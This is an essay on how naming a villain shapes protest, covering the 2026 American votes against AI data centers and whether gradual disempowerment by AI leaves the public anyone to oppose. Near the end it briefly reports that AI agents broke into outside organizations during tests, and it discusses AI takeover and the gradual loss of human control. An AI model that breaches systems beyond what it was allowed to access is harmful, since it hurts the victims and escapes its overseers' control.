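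Scapegoats can also have nothing to do with the harm. In *Shifting Punishment onto Minorities*, Michal Bauer and colleagues (2023) ran a game with real money in Slovakia. One player could take money from another, and a participant who learned of it could then reduce the earnings of an unrelated bystander. When nobody had been harmed, participants treated bystanders from the Roma minority no worse than others. When someone from their own group had been harmed, they punished an innocent bystander more than twice as much if that person was Roma. Workers who blame immigrants for jobs lost to machines may be doing something similar, though many of them probably believe that immigrants are at fault.

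### Other costs of having a villain

A villain can divide a movement's potential supporters. Crow and Jones report that people tend to accept stories that fit their existing values, so an environmentalist may see an oil company as a villain while a conservative sees a business that employs her neighbors. MADD avoided this problem by choosing a villain both parties could condemn, the drunk driver. When it moved beyond drunk drivers, libertarians accused it of bringing back Prohibition, and a representative of the beverage industry said its measures were making outcasts of responsible social drinkers. Climate campaigners chose a more divisive villain. American opinion on climate change was already divided by party before the campaigns against oil companies began, so the campaigns can't have caused most of the division. But accusing an industry that gives most of its political money to one party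 is unlikely to have made that party's voters easier to win over.

Punishing a villain can also leave the cause of the harm untouched. State-owned companies now produce a large share of the world's fossil fuels, and few of them are vulnerable to American lawsuits or university divestment. If campaigners bankrupted ExxonMobil and demand for oil stayed the same, other producers would replace much of its output. The Dutch appeal court had this worry about Shell, and Thompson's officials use a version of the same argument as an excuse.

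The tobacco settlement shows that a campaign can reduce a harm even when the punishment falls on people it wasn't meant for. In 1998 the largest cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 American states about $206 billion over 25 years. They immediately raised prices by 45 cents a pack, so smokers paid much of the bill, and the states spent only a small part of the money on preventing smoking. But people smoke less when cigarettes become more expensive. Had the companies paid out of their profits, as most people who wanted them punished would have preferred, fewer smokers would have quit. A campaign that judges its success by how much the villain suffers could overlook a remedy like this one, or even oppose it.

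The worst harm from naming a villain falls on individuals. In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in Manhattan, and many people online celebrated. An Emerson College poll later that month found that 68 percent of American voters considered the killer's actions unacceptable and 17 percent acceptable, though 41 percent of voters under thirty found them acceptable. Americans had blamed the medical industry for years, and someone could attack a person who represented it without any organizer urging violence. The company appointed a new chief executive the following month. The killing supports Gamson's warning about personalizing a problem, since an identifiable person is far easier to attack than a method of paying for health care.

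### When naming a villain helps

Naming a villain seems to work best when the accused could end the harm. In the 1980s hundreds of millions of people used refrigerators and spray cans containing chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, but only a few companies made the chemicals. The largest, DuPont, opposed strict controls for years. Governments agreed on limits in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and DuPont announced the next year that it would stop production. It could sell substitutes, so stopping did not ruin it. Oil companies are harder to move because no substitute they could sell would preserve most of their business.

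Proof that the culprit had a choice also helps. The ExxonMobil documents, like the story about management's mistakes in Di Tella and Rodrik's layoff experiment, identified something specific that the company needn't have done. A memo in which the directors rejected a cheap way to keep the staff would help the mail-order company's clerks more than speeches about greed.

The effect of naming a culprit depends as much on the audience as on the culprit. People who already blame a company would probably take more action if someone told them what to demand and introduced them to others who had won it. Naming a culprit could add more where people blame nobody or blame the victims. Repetition probably matters too. A single story changed opinions about the villain but not about policy, while years of advertisements seem to have changed teenagers' behavior.

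Organizers can usually choose between naming a person and naming an office or a rule. Guatemalans who demanded the attorney general's resignation had to name her, because she was personally using her powers against an election result. If a successor would make the same decisions for the same reasons, as at UnitedHealthcare, naming the individual puts that person in danger and does very little for the campaign. The campaign can instead accuse the company and name the rule it wants changed.

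## Whom did the public blame for AI in 2026?

In 2026 many Americans who were unhappy about AI had someone to blame and something to vote against. Most of the organized opposition concerned data centers, the warehouses of computers that AI companies use to train and run their systems. A data center has an address and an owner, and building one usually requires permission from local officials, whom residents can lobby or vote out. People complained mainly about data centers' effects on their neighbors. Polls found that people also distrusted AI companies' motives and wanted AI development to slow down, but they had fewer ways to act on those views.

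### The building next door

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces the movement against data centers largely to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution challenged a facility owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI over its pollution and the lack of public oversight. Black and Latino residents of Joliet, Illinois, who later voted to restrict data centers, had long fought pollution from warehouses and trucks. Campaigners in such places already saw industries as taking the profits and leaving the neighbors with the damage, and data centers easily fit that explanation.

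Opposition to AI data centers was already widespread by the spring. In March, 65 percent of the 1,397 American adults in a Quinnipiac telephone poll opposed having one in their community. Opponents mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise, as Birnbaum reported in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*. In a Gallup poll in May, about seven in ten were opposed. The left-wing news site Truthout reported in *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) that more than 500 local jurisdictions had approved moratoriums or bans before the November elections.

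A data center can give people someone to blame for rising electricity bills. Rates rise for many reasons, and a household can't tell from its bill who is responsible. But a utility may have to pay for new power plants, transmission lines and substations to serve a data center, and if it spreads that cost over all its customers, households pay part of it. A resident whose bill goes up in the year a data center opens has a plausible culprit, though fuel prices may have raised the bill more.

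In *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), survey researchers report asking 1,000 American adults in August to explain their views on data centers in their own words. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent the quality of life nearby, and 10 percent utility costs, while another 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Most of the objections would therefore have applied to any noisy factory that used a lot of water. As in March, 65 percent opposed a data center in their community, including 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans.

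Some people may oppose data centers partly because they are angry at the AI industry. In *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, says that concerns about data centers include anger at the power of tech companies, and that blocking the buildings gives people a tangible way to fight back. Few people have a say in what an AI company does with its models, but they may have a say in what it builds near their town.

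Similar opposition had appeared outside the United States before the American campaign. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, a local party that opposed a huge data center planned by Meta came first in the council election of March 2022, and Meta dropped the project that summer. The 2026 votes and polls described here are all American, and people elsewhere may blame AI companies for different things or blame them less.

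### The face of data centers

Politicians took up the issue at different speeds. In Georgia it was already prominent in 2025, when Democrats won two seats on the five-member Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity rates. In Ohio, candidates paid it almost no attention that year, according to *‘Pitchfork Populism’ Over Data Centers Rattles Ohio’s U.S. Senate Race* (Gearino, 2026). By the summer of 2026 it dominated the state's Senate race between the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, and his Democratic challenger, former senator Sherrod Brown.

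Husted had been Ohio's lieutenant governor and had backed a large tax break for data center construction. Brown released two advertisements on the subject on July 20, as Parks (2026) reported in *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters*, and his campaign later called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". It accused him of giving out-of-state corporations $2.5 billion in tax breaks so they would fill the state with 226 data centers. One advertisement played only the loud static noise of a data center, with a caption calling Husted the industry's champion.

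The accusation left out most of the people responsible. The legislature had to pass the tax break, and companies had their own reasons to build in Ohio, which has cheap land and plenty of power plants. Brown had also welcomed the industry, celebrating Amazon's investments in central Ohio a decade earlier, according to WVXU's *Ohio’s U.S. Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026). Husted called him a hypocrite. In News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio U.S. Senate candidates make their case to voters* (2026), Brown replied that he had supported only one project, which had received no big subsidies and which the local communities had known about.

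Brown's attack fits Gamson's advice to connect large forces to particular people. Ohioans could vote Husted out of office, which they couldn't do to Amazon or Meta. Brown could also point to the tax break as a choice, because the state could have declined to subsidize the buildings. By calling its beneficiaries "billionaire data center people", he suggested a motive. He presented an increase in electricity bills that had many causes as something Husted had done for rich friends.

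The attack alarmed Republicans. In August the news site Axios published a leaked memo that the party's Senate campaign committee had sent to tech companies. The committee called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" and warned that if he lost and data centers got the blame, politicians across the country would avoid them. According to News 5 Cleveland's *As early voting in Ohio begins*, the committee asked the companies to repair their own image because a campaign could not fix the "toxic brand" of a whole economic sector.

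Husted had already begun to retreat. In late July, days after Brown's advertisements appeared, he said that the state should stop awarding the tax break and that data centers had "earned that backlash", according to WVXU's *Republicans worry data centers will cost Jon Husted his Senate seat* (2026). He also sponsored a bill to make data centers pay for the power infrastructure they need, and the House passed it. By the autumn both candidates agreed that households should not pay and that local communities should decide. Brown may have won this concession by making the issue personal, but data centers were so unpopular that polls alone might have moved Husted.

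Republicans offered other culprits. President Donald Trump said many people thought the backlash was "sort of a PR attack by China". Nick Owens, an activist against data centers in Ohio, replied that nobody in his movement was paid or from China. But Owens didn't accept Brown's story either. He thought both parties were complicit, an accusation that is less useful to a candidate but arguably more accurate.

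### The November elections

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers. The industry lost 40 of them, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), a count for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia.

| What voters decided on | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial bans | 17 | Approved |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Approved |
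| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Advisory votes against data centers | 2 | Approved |
| Advisory votes in favor of data centers | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezoning or approval for particular sites | 6 | Defeated |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Defeated |

The exception, Harwood, has fewer than a thousand residents and voted on a review of several kinds of industrial development. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. Many of the margins were large. About 77 percent of voters in Edgewater, Florida, and 82 percent in Alhambra, California, favored a ban.

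Other trackers give different totals. The research firm Redbud Consulting counted 47 measures, and restrictions had passed in 44 of the 45 with results, according to KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Some of the difference probably comes from which measures each tracker includes. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes measures that ask directly about data centers, among them voter-approval rules written to stop one. Some early reports were also incomplete. Late on election night, Redbud's tracker showed 33 restrictive measures passed or leading, with about a dozen still uncounted. No tracker showed more than one clear victory for the industry.

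Residents put most of these questions on the ballot themselves by collecting signatures, which takes far more effort than answering a poll. Of the 38 measures on Ballotpedia's September list, 31 qualified through citizens' petitions and local governments referred the other seven, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot*, a survey for a lobbying firm (Montminy 2026). Tech companies and their allies lost despite outspending the local campaigns by roughly 100 to 1, according to the campaign group Data Center Resistance.

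Petitioners had less success at the state level. Ohio activists wanted a constitutional amendment to ban data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts, but they didn't collect the required 413,487 signatures by July 1. They now hope for a vote in November 2027. No statewide measure went to a vote in 2026, so the record of 40 out of 41 comes from places where enough people cared to organize a vote.

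Most of the winning measures restrict particular kinds of project. As National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains, many apply only to projects above a certain size, such as 25 megawatts, or for a limited time, such as 180 days, and state law often protects projects that are already approved. It advises developers that existing data centers may become more valuable because new ones are harder to build. The companies that built first could therefore profit from the campaign against data centers.

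Brown beat Husted in the Senate race by 50 percent to 45.1, while restrictions on data centers won with more than 70 percent in the Ohio towns of Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton, according to the campaigners who backed them. A Republican who disliked data centers could vote for a ban in her town without helping a Democrat, but voting for Brown meant voting against her party. In the August survey, a quarter of the people who opposed data centers still planned to vote for the Republican candidate for the House of Representatives. The towns were probably also more hostile to data centers than Ohio as a whole, so the comparison can't show how much support the issue lost by being tied to a politician.

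### How much did AI matter to voters?

Democrats Gina Hinojosa of Texas and Keisha Lance Bottoms of Georgia won governorships after campaigning partly on pausing data center construction. Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Democrats also took control of Georgia's Public Service Commission for the first time since 1996, as Ruddock (2026) describes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans had understood that "the same people who are closing our schools" were giving billions to data centers.

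According to the Free Press Journal, 56 percent of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that they were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial one. The two figures may come from the same answers, because American networks have usually shared a single exit poll.

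About nine in ten voters called corruption and the cost of living major factors in a CBS News (2026) poll that let them choose any number of issues. A separate survey of voters for the Associated Press used a stricter measure, and only about a quarter called AI data centers crucial, although about three-quarters opposed having one nearby. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters said the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten said it was the state of democracy. Marquette polling in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centers but greater concern about the cost of living and immigration.

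Data centers may still have decided some close races, and the issue overlaps with the cost of living through electricity bills. In the August survey, people who opposed data centers were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. But some of them may have chosen a Democrat first and come to dislike data centers through the campaign, much as Russian workers may have learned at a demonstration whom to blame.

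It is hard to credit Husted's defeat to Brown's accusation. Two days after the election, Democrats had gained at least 262 state legislative seats nationwide, so a Republican senator would probably have struggled whatever the issue. News 5 Cleveland's *Data centers remain a flashpoint in Ohio's U.S. Senate race* reported that in September fuel prices, which had risen because of the war in Iran, were also competing with data centers for Ohio voters' attention. Keith Durkin, whose institute at Ohio Northern University polled the state in October, told FOX 2 Detroit for *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) that it was difficult to draw a direct causal line to candidates' losses.

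Durkin's poll also gives little sign that Brown's campaign made Ohioans dislike data centers more. After three months of advertisements, 55 percent of Ohio adults opposed construction in their communities, ten points fewer than in the national polls of March and August. The gap may only reflect differences in the questions pollsters asked. By tying the issue to a candidate, the campaign most likely showed people who already objected to data centers whom to vote against.

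### After the elections

The industry responded quickly to the complaints. On November 5 OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centers need and to introduce new environmental protection plans. It also asked legislators for clear rules. Keeping these promises would address many of the objections people raised in polls without slowing OpenAI's work on AI. Trump instead threatened to penalize American companies that build data centers abroad.

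Democrats seem to have gained from the issue. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reported in late November that voters in battleground areas preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI data centers by 21 points. Hart Research conducted the poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in the result. If Democrats now become the party against data centers, Republicans who oppose them may find it harder to say so, and the wide agreement behind the local measures could shrink.

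More local votes were due in December. Clarksville, Arkansas, was to vote on December 1 on bonds for two data centers, and Mandan, North Dakota, on December 15 on a ban, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Campaigners in Massachusetts have proposed a statewide measure for 2028 that would require two-thirds of local voters to approve a data center. Analysts told Reuters they expected tighter regulation more than broad bans, and thought projects might move to other states.

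### What people think AI companies want

The votes were about data centers, but Americans also held strong views about the companies that use them. In May, CBS News (2026) and the polling firm YouGov asked 2,064 adults about possible reasons AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to gain more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine or make everyday tasks easier.

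These beliefs could affect blame, since participants in Bigman and colleagues' experiments were angrier at a biased program when they knew its makers were sexist. If most Americans already believe that AI companies are after power, fewer will treat the results as an accident. In Stone's terms, they have an intentional story about AI. That story may be weak, since the pollsters offered the motives and respondents only had to agree. People can also believe that a company wants to replace workers without thinking it wrong, as many of Ladreit's readers did.

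In the Quinnipiac poll in March, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. Most also expected it to reduce job opportunities. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, in which 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

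In these answers, people hold the government responsible for the remedy, but few trust it to provide one. In the CBS poll, two-thirds thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure that people use AI appropriately. In October, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, yet few Americans thought either party had an advantage on the issue. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. A voter who wanted slower development could not do much about it by switching parties, unlike a voter who wanted her town to refuse a data center.

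Two interviews about the October poll illustrate the difference a culprit can make. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, blamed the government for letting AI companies "do whatever they want". Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, feared that self-driving trucks would take his job, but he named no one responsible and concluded, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His resignation fits Gamson's argument, but we can't tell from two interviews how common either reaction is.

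### Opponents who ask for restraint

Some of the people the public could most easily blame for AI have joined the call for a slower pace. In September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself. The broadcaster KSAT reported that industry insiders, including people who had recently left AI companies, warned about the technology at a New York City Council hearing on October 5.

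Unlike tobacco and oil executives, Amodei has asked governments to hold his industry back, and campaigners can't easily rally people against an executive who makes the same demand they do. In his proposals, he also describes the pace of AI development as a problem of competition, in which no company or country can safely slow down alone. Stone calls this kind of explanation a complex cause, and it shifts blame from any one company toward its rivals and governments. Trump helped make himself the obstacle by opposing a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

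But a company whose leader has publicly described the danger can't later say that it didn't know, and critics can ask why it went on building. They can also point to political spending. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the billionaires who put tens of millions of dollars into electing candidates friendly to AI and lobbying for light regulation. One executive's donation doesn't prove that another is insincere, but an organizer could use the warnings and the donation to make a plausible accusation of hypocrisy, as Husted did with Brown's old press releases.

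Companies also gave the public something easier to blame than competition when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organizations during tests. Each break-in had a victim, a date and a company responsible for the system that did it. Bermeo thinks slow declines lack this kind of triggering event. It is unclear whether the break-ins changed public opinion, because the October poll had no earlier figure on human control for comparison. The break-ins also invite a limited accusation, that a company was careless with its tests, which it can answer with better security.

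## Which parts of gradual disempowerment have no one to oppose?

Gradual disempowerment could happen in the economy, in culture and in the state, and people would have a much clearer opponent in some of these areas than in others. It doesn't require a break-in, or anything else that would make the news. Better security would not stop a bank from replacing its loan officers with software, or a widower from talking to an AI companion instead of his neighbors.

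| Mechanism | Who decides | Who gains | Whom people could name | Would defeating them restore influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms replace workers | Directors, firm by firm | Owners and customers | The firm, its directors, the software's maker | Only until a cheaper rival takes the firm's customers |
| People rely on AI companions | The companies that design them, and each user | The companies and many users | A particular company | Partly, but users could switch to another companion |
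| AI produces most culture | Nobody decides the whole | Platforms, producers and audiences | A platform | Hardly, since audiences would find the same material elsewhere |
| Officials rely on AI advice | Ministers, agency heads and the officials themselves | Officials, suppliers and people who want quick service | A minister or a supplier | Only if the successor still has capable human advisers |
| States need citizens less | Nobody decides it, though legislators set the taxes | Governments and AI companies | The government or its leader | Only if the next government gives citizens a lasting hold on the revenue |

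Most of these rows contain someone who could be blamed. A target is missing if nobody made the decision that people object to. It is replaceable if somebody did, but anyone else in the same position would have made the same decision. Campaigners can identify a replaceable target, get angry at it and defeat it, and find a year later that little has changed, so they need a rule that also binds its rivals and successors. If the target is missing, they have to find somebody responsible for the remedy.

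### Firms that replace their workers

Suppose the clerks at the mail-order company win. The directors apologize and rehire all two hundred, which adds two dollars to the cost of each order. A rival that kept its software now charges two dollars less. Customers may sympathize with the clerks, but enough of them buy from the rival that the company has to lay people off again three years later. The clerks lose their jobs even though they had a visible opponent and beat it.

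To keep those jobs, the clerks would need terms that cover the rival too. Hollywood's screenwriters got something like this in 2023, because their union bargained with the major studios as a group, so no studio could gain an advantage by ignoring the rules on AI. Jedlička thinks such resistance may grow, since many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals who may be better placed to organize than earlier victims of automation, but he grants that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. An industry agreement also binds only the firms that sign it, so if a foreign company can ship parcels to the same customers, the clerks need their government to act as well.

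A more promising opponent might be the people who own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that when people stop earning wages, the income goes to whoever owns the capital, and the owners are human. Even if AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax more than half. On this view, the danger is that a few people become enormously powerful, not that everyone loses power. That would be much easier to organize against, because owners have names and taxable property.

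One author of the original paper replied that income in someone's name doesn't always give that person control. His example is the British tax authority, which descends from officials who collected customs for the king in about the thirteenth century. The king then had a lot of say over how the money was spent. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king now has almost no say. An owner whose AI systems invest and spend on her behalf might be in a similar position. If so, people who defeated the owners would gain the income but perhaps not the control.

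### AI companions and AI-made culture

The company behind an AI companion, a chatbot that people treat as a friend or partner, is easy to identify, but its users may defend it. Jedlička cites a 2026 experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. Campaigners trying to shut down a companion company would be asking some people to give up what feels to them like a relationship.

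He also expects the opposite reaction. A person who feels that an AI carer is watching her, or telling her how to live, may rebel against it. Psychologists call this "reactance", the urge to win back a freedom that people believe someone is taking from them. He considers both outcomes plausible and does not say which would be more common.

A companion company is also replaceable. In the version of gradual disempowerment that *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds most convincing, companies sell AI that subtly flatters people, and customers care less and less whether it tells them the truth. A company that made its companion more honest would lose those customers to one that didn't. Campaigners could get around this with a standard that every company has to meet, but they would be imposing it on many users who like the product as it is.

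It is harder to say who makes the decisions in AI-made culture. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for human work used to limit how harmful a culture could become. A creed that taught its followers to stop farming would die out with them. If machines did the farming, the creed could spread through small choices by viewers, advertisers and platforms, without anyone intending harm or choosing the result.

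The commentary accepts that point about farming and creeds but replies that people would still decide what to watch and buy. People exploited by AI would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. It admits that this argument isn't conclusive. The paper's author answered that culture shapes what people want, so they can't easily rely on their wants to correct it. He pointed to anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, that influence right-wing political discussion in the United States. Influence over culture doesn't require wealth, so campaigners who looked for a rich culprit might look in the wrong place.

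Another reader of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* was more hopeful about culture. He argued that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire because hardly any writer who flattered the aristocracy was as witty. If AI made engaging work cheap to produce, groups that defended human control could compete using only 1 percent of the AI that produces content. People might then resist by making and choosing other culture, without having to defeat an opponent, but only if enough of them noticed a difference and preferred the alternative.

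### Officials who rely on AI advice

A town's planning office starts using an AI system to assess building permits. Its recommendations are good and the planners nearly always accept them. Over ten years the experienced planners retire, and the town hires fewer people to replace them. Residents who dislike a decision can vote out the mayor, but the new mayor finds that nobody on staff can assess a permit without the system.

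*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar sequence for a future in which AI can do nearly all intellectual work. Institutions that direct resources to whatever is most conspicuous come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive. They delegate more, people lose the ability to do the work, and eventually nobody can contest the results. None of this requires malice. Selectively amplifying outrage contributes to the process by making deliberation seem inefficient. That should worry campaigners, since most of them try to produce outrage. A public that angrily demands instant action from a ministry may give it another reason to let software decide.

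The decline may also be hard to see as it happens. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not detect small losses of human control until commanders had ceded their authority. It suggests that researchers track such systems over time to catch the loss earlier. Regular measurements could also help organizers, because when a published figure falls below an agreed limit, people can point to the date and question a minister about it.

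Whether there is someone to oppose depends largely on whom the government's AI systems serve. In his reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper's author argued that if the systems served the American state as an institution, officials would end up approving whatever the systems prepared, and no human would hold much real power. If they served the president personally, he would become something like a dictator, and both the state and its citizens would fight that. The author therefore expects people to resist a person more readily than a process. He gives no evidence for this, and the record of democratic backsliding is less encouraging about how well people fight a leader.

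Another reader objected that the slow loss may not stay quiet, because British kings fought to keep their powers. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed, and James II tried again and lost his throne. The reader concluded that an AI takeover would probably be violent too. A milder conclusion also seems possible, that open conflict may begin when someone tries to use a power they no longer have. If a minister overruled the AI system and found that her department could not carry out the order, the public would have something definite to argue about.

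### States that need their citizens less

Nobody decides that citizens should matter less. A legislature taxes AI companies because they have the money, and voters may be pleased because their own taxes fall. A reader commenting on Jan Kulveit's essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* explains the danger of this shift with an idea from *The Dictator's Handbook*, a book on how rulers stay in power. A government that depends on skilled workers and transport for its tax revenue will pay for schools and roads, but one with gold near its ports doesn't need to.

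The same reader mentions Belarus, where people filled the streets after Alexander Lukashenko claimed to have won an election, but their protests did not sway him. The reader thinks the protesters had no bargaining power. They had a clear antagonist, so this suggests that people who know exactly whom to oppose can still fail for lack of leverage. But the example is imperfect, because Lukashenko did depend on workers, some of whom went on strike in 2020, and he also had a loyal police force and support from Russia.

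If citizens replaced a government that no longer needed them, the next one would not need them either. They would have to change where the money goes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that the state could give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People's income would then no longer depend on each new government's generosity. One objection is that property rights also depend on the state to enforce them. The commentary answers that this is already the case. That is true, but today's governments have a reason to keep enforcing those rights because they need people to work.

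### Why a missing opponent might matter

People can resist most effectively early on, when firms still need workers and governments still need taxpayers, but that is also when they have lost the least and have the least reason to complain. An antagonist matters most then, because one clear act by one person, such as President Yoon's declaration of martial law, can lead people to protest before they have suffered much. Without such an act, people may wait until the harm itself is obvious, and by then firms may need so few workers that a strike has little effect.

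*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* distinguishes losing influence from losing the means to restore it. A society could keep much of its influence while its chances of recovery got worse. People who looked only at their present influence would misjudge their situation, and without an opponent, little would correct them. Officials and voters could keep their formal authority for some time after losing their effective influence.

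Responsibility for the remedy can also be hard to place. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit describes how other researchers respond when he explains the hypothesis. If he says people will lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute income. If he says the state will need its citizens less, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will protect people. If he raises culture, they look to the economy or the government. Each answer is reasonable, but all three systems are weakening for the same reason. This is a problem for anyone who hopes the public will hold the government responsible, because the government's willingness to act is one of the things people would be losing.

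Kulveit also reports that clever people's attention tends to drift from the argument to more familiar AI risks. Several of those risks involve an AI that seeks power, so his listeners may be replacing a harm that has no antagonist with one that does. He calls his report subjective, and readers of the essay suggested more ordinary explanations. Some said that people have little time for long papers or find the threat too vague to work on. One said that most people who hear a short summary just think the argument is wrong.

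Many people may also think resistance is foolish. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* cites the political theorist Langdon Winner's warning that once a technology is entrenched, its defenders dismiss anyone who won't adapt to it as "dreamers and fools". Half of the readers in the experiment on layoffs thought layoffs caused by technology were inevitable. A campaign can answer claims of inevitability well by pointing to a known culprit and a known alternative, but it can't do this when its target is missing or replaceable.

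Even the people who run AI companies may be poor targets for protest. According to a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, those close to AI development partly deceive themselves about how much they control it, because rivalry between nations and the ideas of their own circle carry them along. If so, an executive who gave in to protesters could change less than they expected. The claim is convenient for executives, though, and nobody has shown that it is true.

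### Why other obstacles might matter more

People can demand a remedy without agreeing on who is to blame. Javeline found that Russians who could single out someone able to solve the wage crisis protested more. Most Americans already want their government to keep AI under human control. The screenwriters got rules on AI from their employers without deciding whether anyone was to blame for AI's existence.

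Critics of the hypothesis add that few people would have to act. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* counts a few leading countries and a handful of AI companies, which dozens of people control. They deal with one another repeatedly, so each can cooperate as long as the others do and retaliate against any who cheat. They could also ask truthful AI systems where their rivalry was leading. Its guess is that everyone losing power, even though developers have solved the technical problem of making AI do what people want, is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If power ends up with a few dozen people, the public will have specific people to oppose.

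The same commentary then gives the case against its own view. There might be twenty leading companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of senior staff and officials. None of them would expect to die, so their selfish reasons to stop would be weak, and they might come to believe that nothing of value was at stake. Governments might also be unable to verify one another's AI systems, since each would have to let in an inspector it had no reason to trust. The commentary finds this case more convincing than expected but still doubts that the risk is large. It also argues that because the process is slow, people could understand it as it unfolds and respond better than they could today.

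Jedlička accuses Kulveit and colleagues of including only feedback that makes matters worse. Their paper deals with revolt mainly by assuming that an AI-enhanced security apparatus would contain it. He thinks that people who expect AI to transform society may act before it does, and that the paper's warning could therefore help to prevent what it predicts. He also expects outcomes to differ between places, and says European countries, which protect workers more strongly, might cope better than the United States. He doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and says that some paths could still end in disempowerment.

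If resistance is weak, there could be several reasons other than a missing opponent. The simplest is that AI helps people. A patient who gets a correct diagnosis from an AI system may know which hospital replaced its doctors and still be grateful. The critics who would welcome decisions by a well-aligned AI would consider weak resistance sensible.

People's own use of AI also makes it harder to mobilize. *Who's in Charge* warns that the output of teams of people and AI assistants may reflect human values less and less, but an employee on such a team keeps her job and perhaps gets a raise. Even if she accepted Young's idea that those who take part in a harmful structure share a duty to change it, acting on that duty would put her position at risk.

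Lost leverage may be the most serious obstacle. A strike works because the employer loses output, and Butterick quotes a warning that democracy, too, depends on ordinary people creating economic value. If they stopped creating it, protesters could still vote for as long as officials respected elections, and boycott for as long as they had money to withhold. Those powers are considerable, but they don't stop a city the way a transport strike does.

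Campaigners also lack a clear demand, which they would need even if they agreed on a culprit. Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the threat seriously, writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knows of no good solution and that all the known options seem horrible.

Researchers could partly separate these explanations. If people hold back because they benefit from AI, those who gain least from it should protest most. If they hold back because they use it themselves, people who avoid AI should be readier to protest than equally worried users. If they lack leverage, large protests would take place and fail, as in Belarus. And if they lack an opponent, giving them a convincing culprit should make them readier to act.

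### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and only show how the obstacles combine. A region has a million adults who are losing some of their influence. We can estimate how many will join a campaign by multiplying that million by four shares: the share who notice the harm, the share of those who blame someone specific, the share of the blamers who think their target can act, and the share of that last group who take part.

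| Situation (all numbers invented) | Notice | Blame someone specific | Think the target can act | Take part | People in the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible opponent | 80% | 60% | 50% | 10% | 24,000 |
| Only blame falls | 80% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 8,000 |
| Blame, confidence and participation all fall | 80% | 20% | 20% | 4% | 1,280 |
| Blame recovers, the other two stay low | 80% | 60% | 20% | 4% | 3,840 |

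When fewer people can name a culprit and nothing else changes, the campaign shrinks by two-thirds, from 24,000 people to 8,000, which is still enough for a large protest. It shrinks to 1,280 when people also doubt that the target can act, perhaps because it is replaceable, and are less willing to take part, perhaps because they like AI or use it at work. Persuading people to blame a particular company as often as before would then triple the campaign to 3,840, still less than a sixth of the turnout against a visible opponent.

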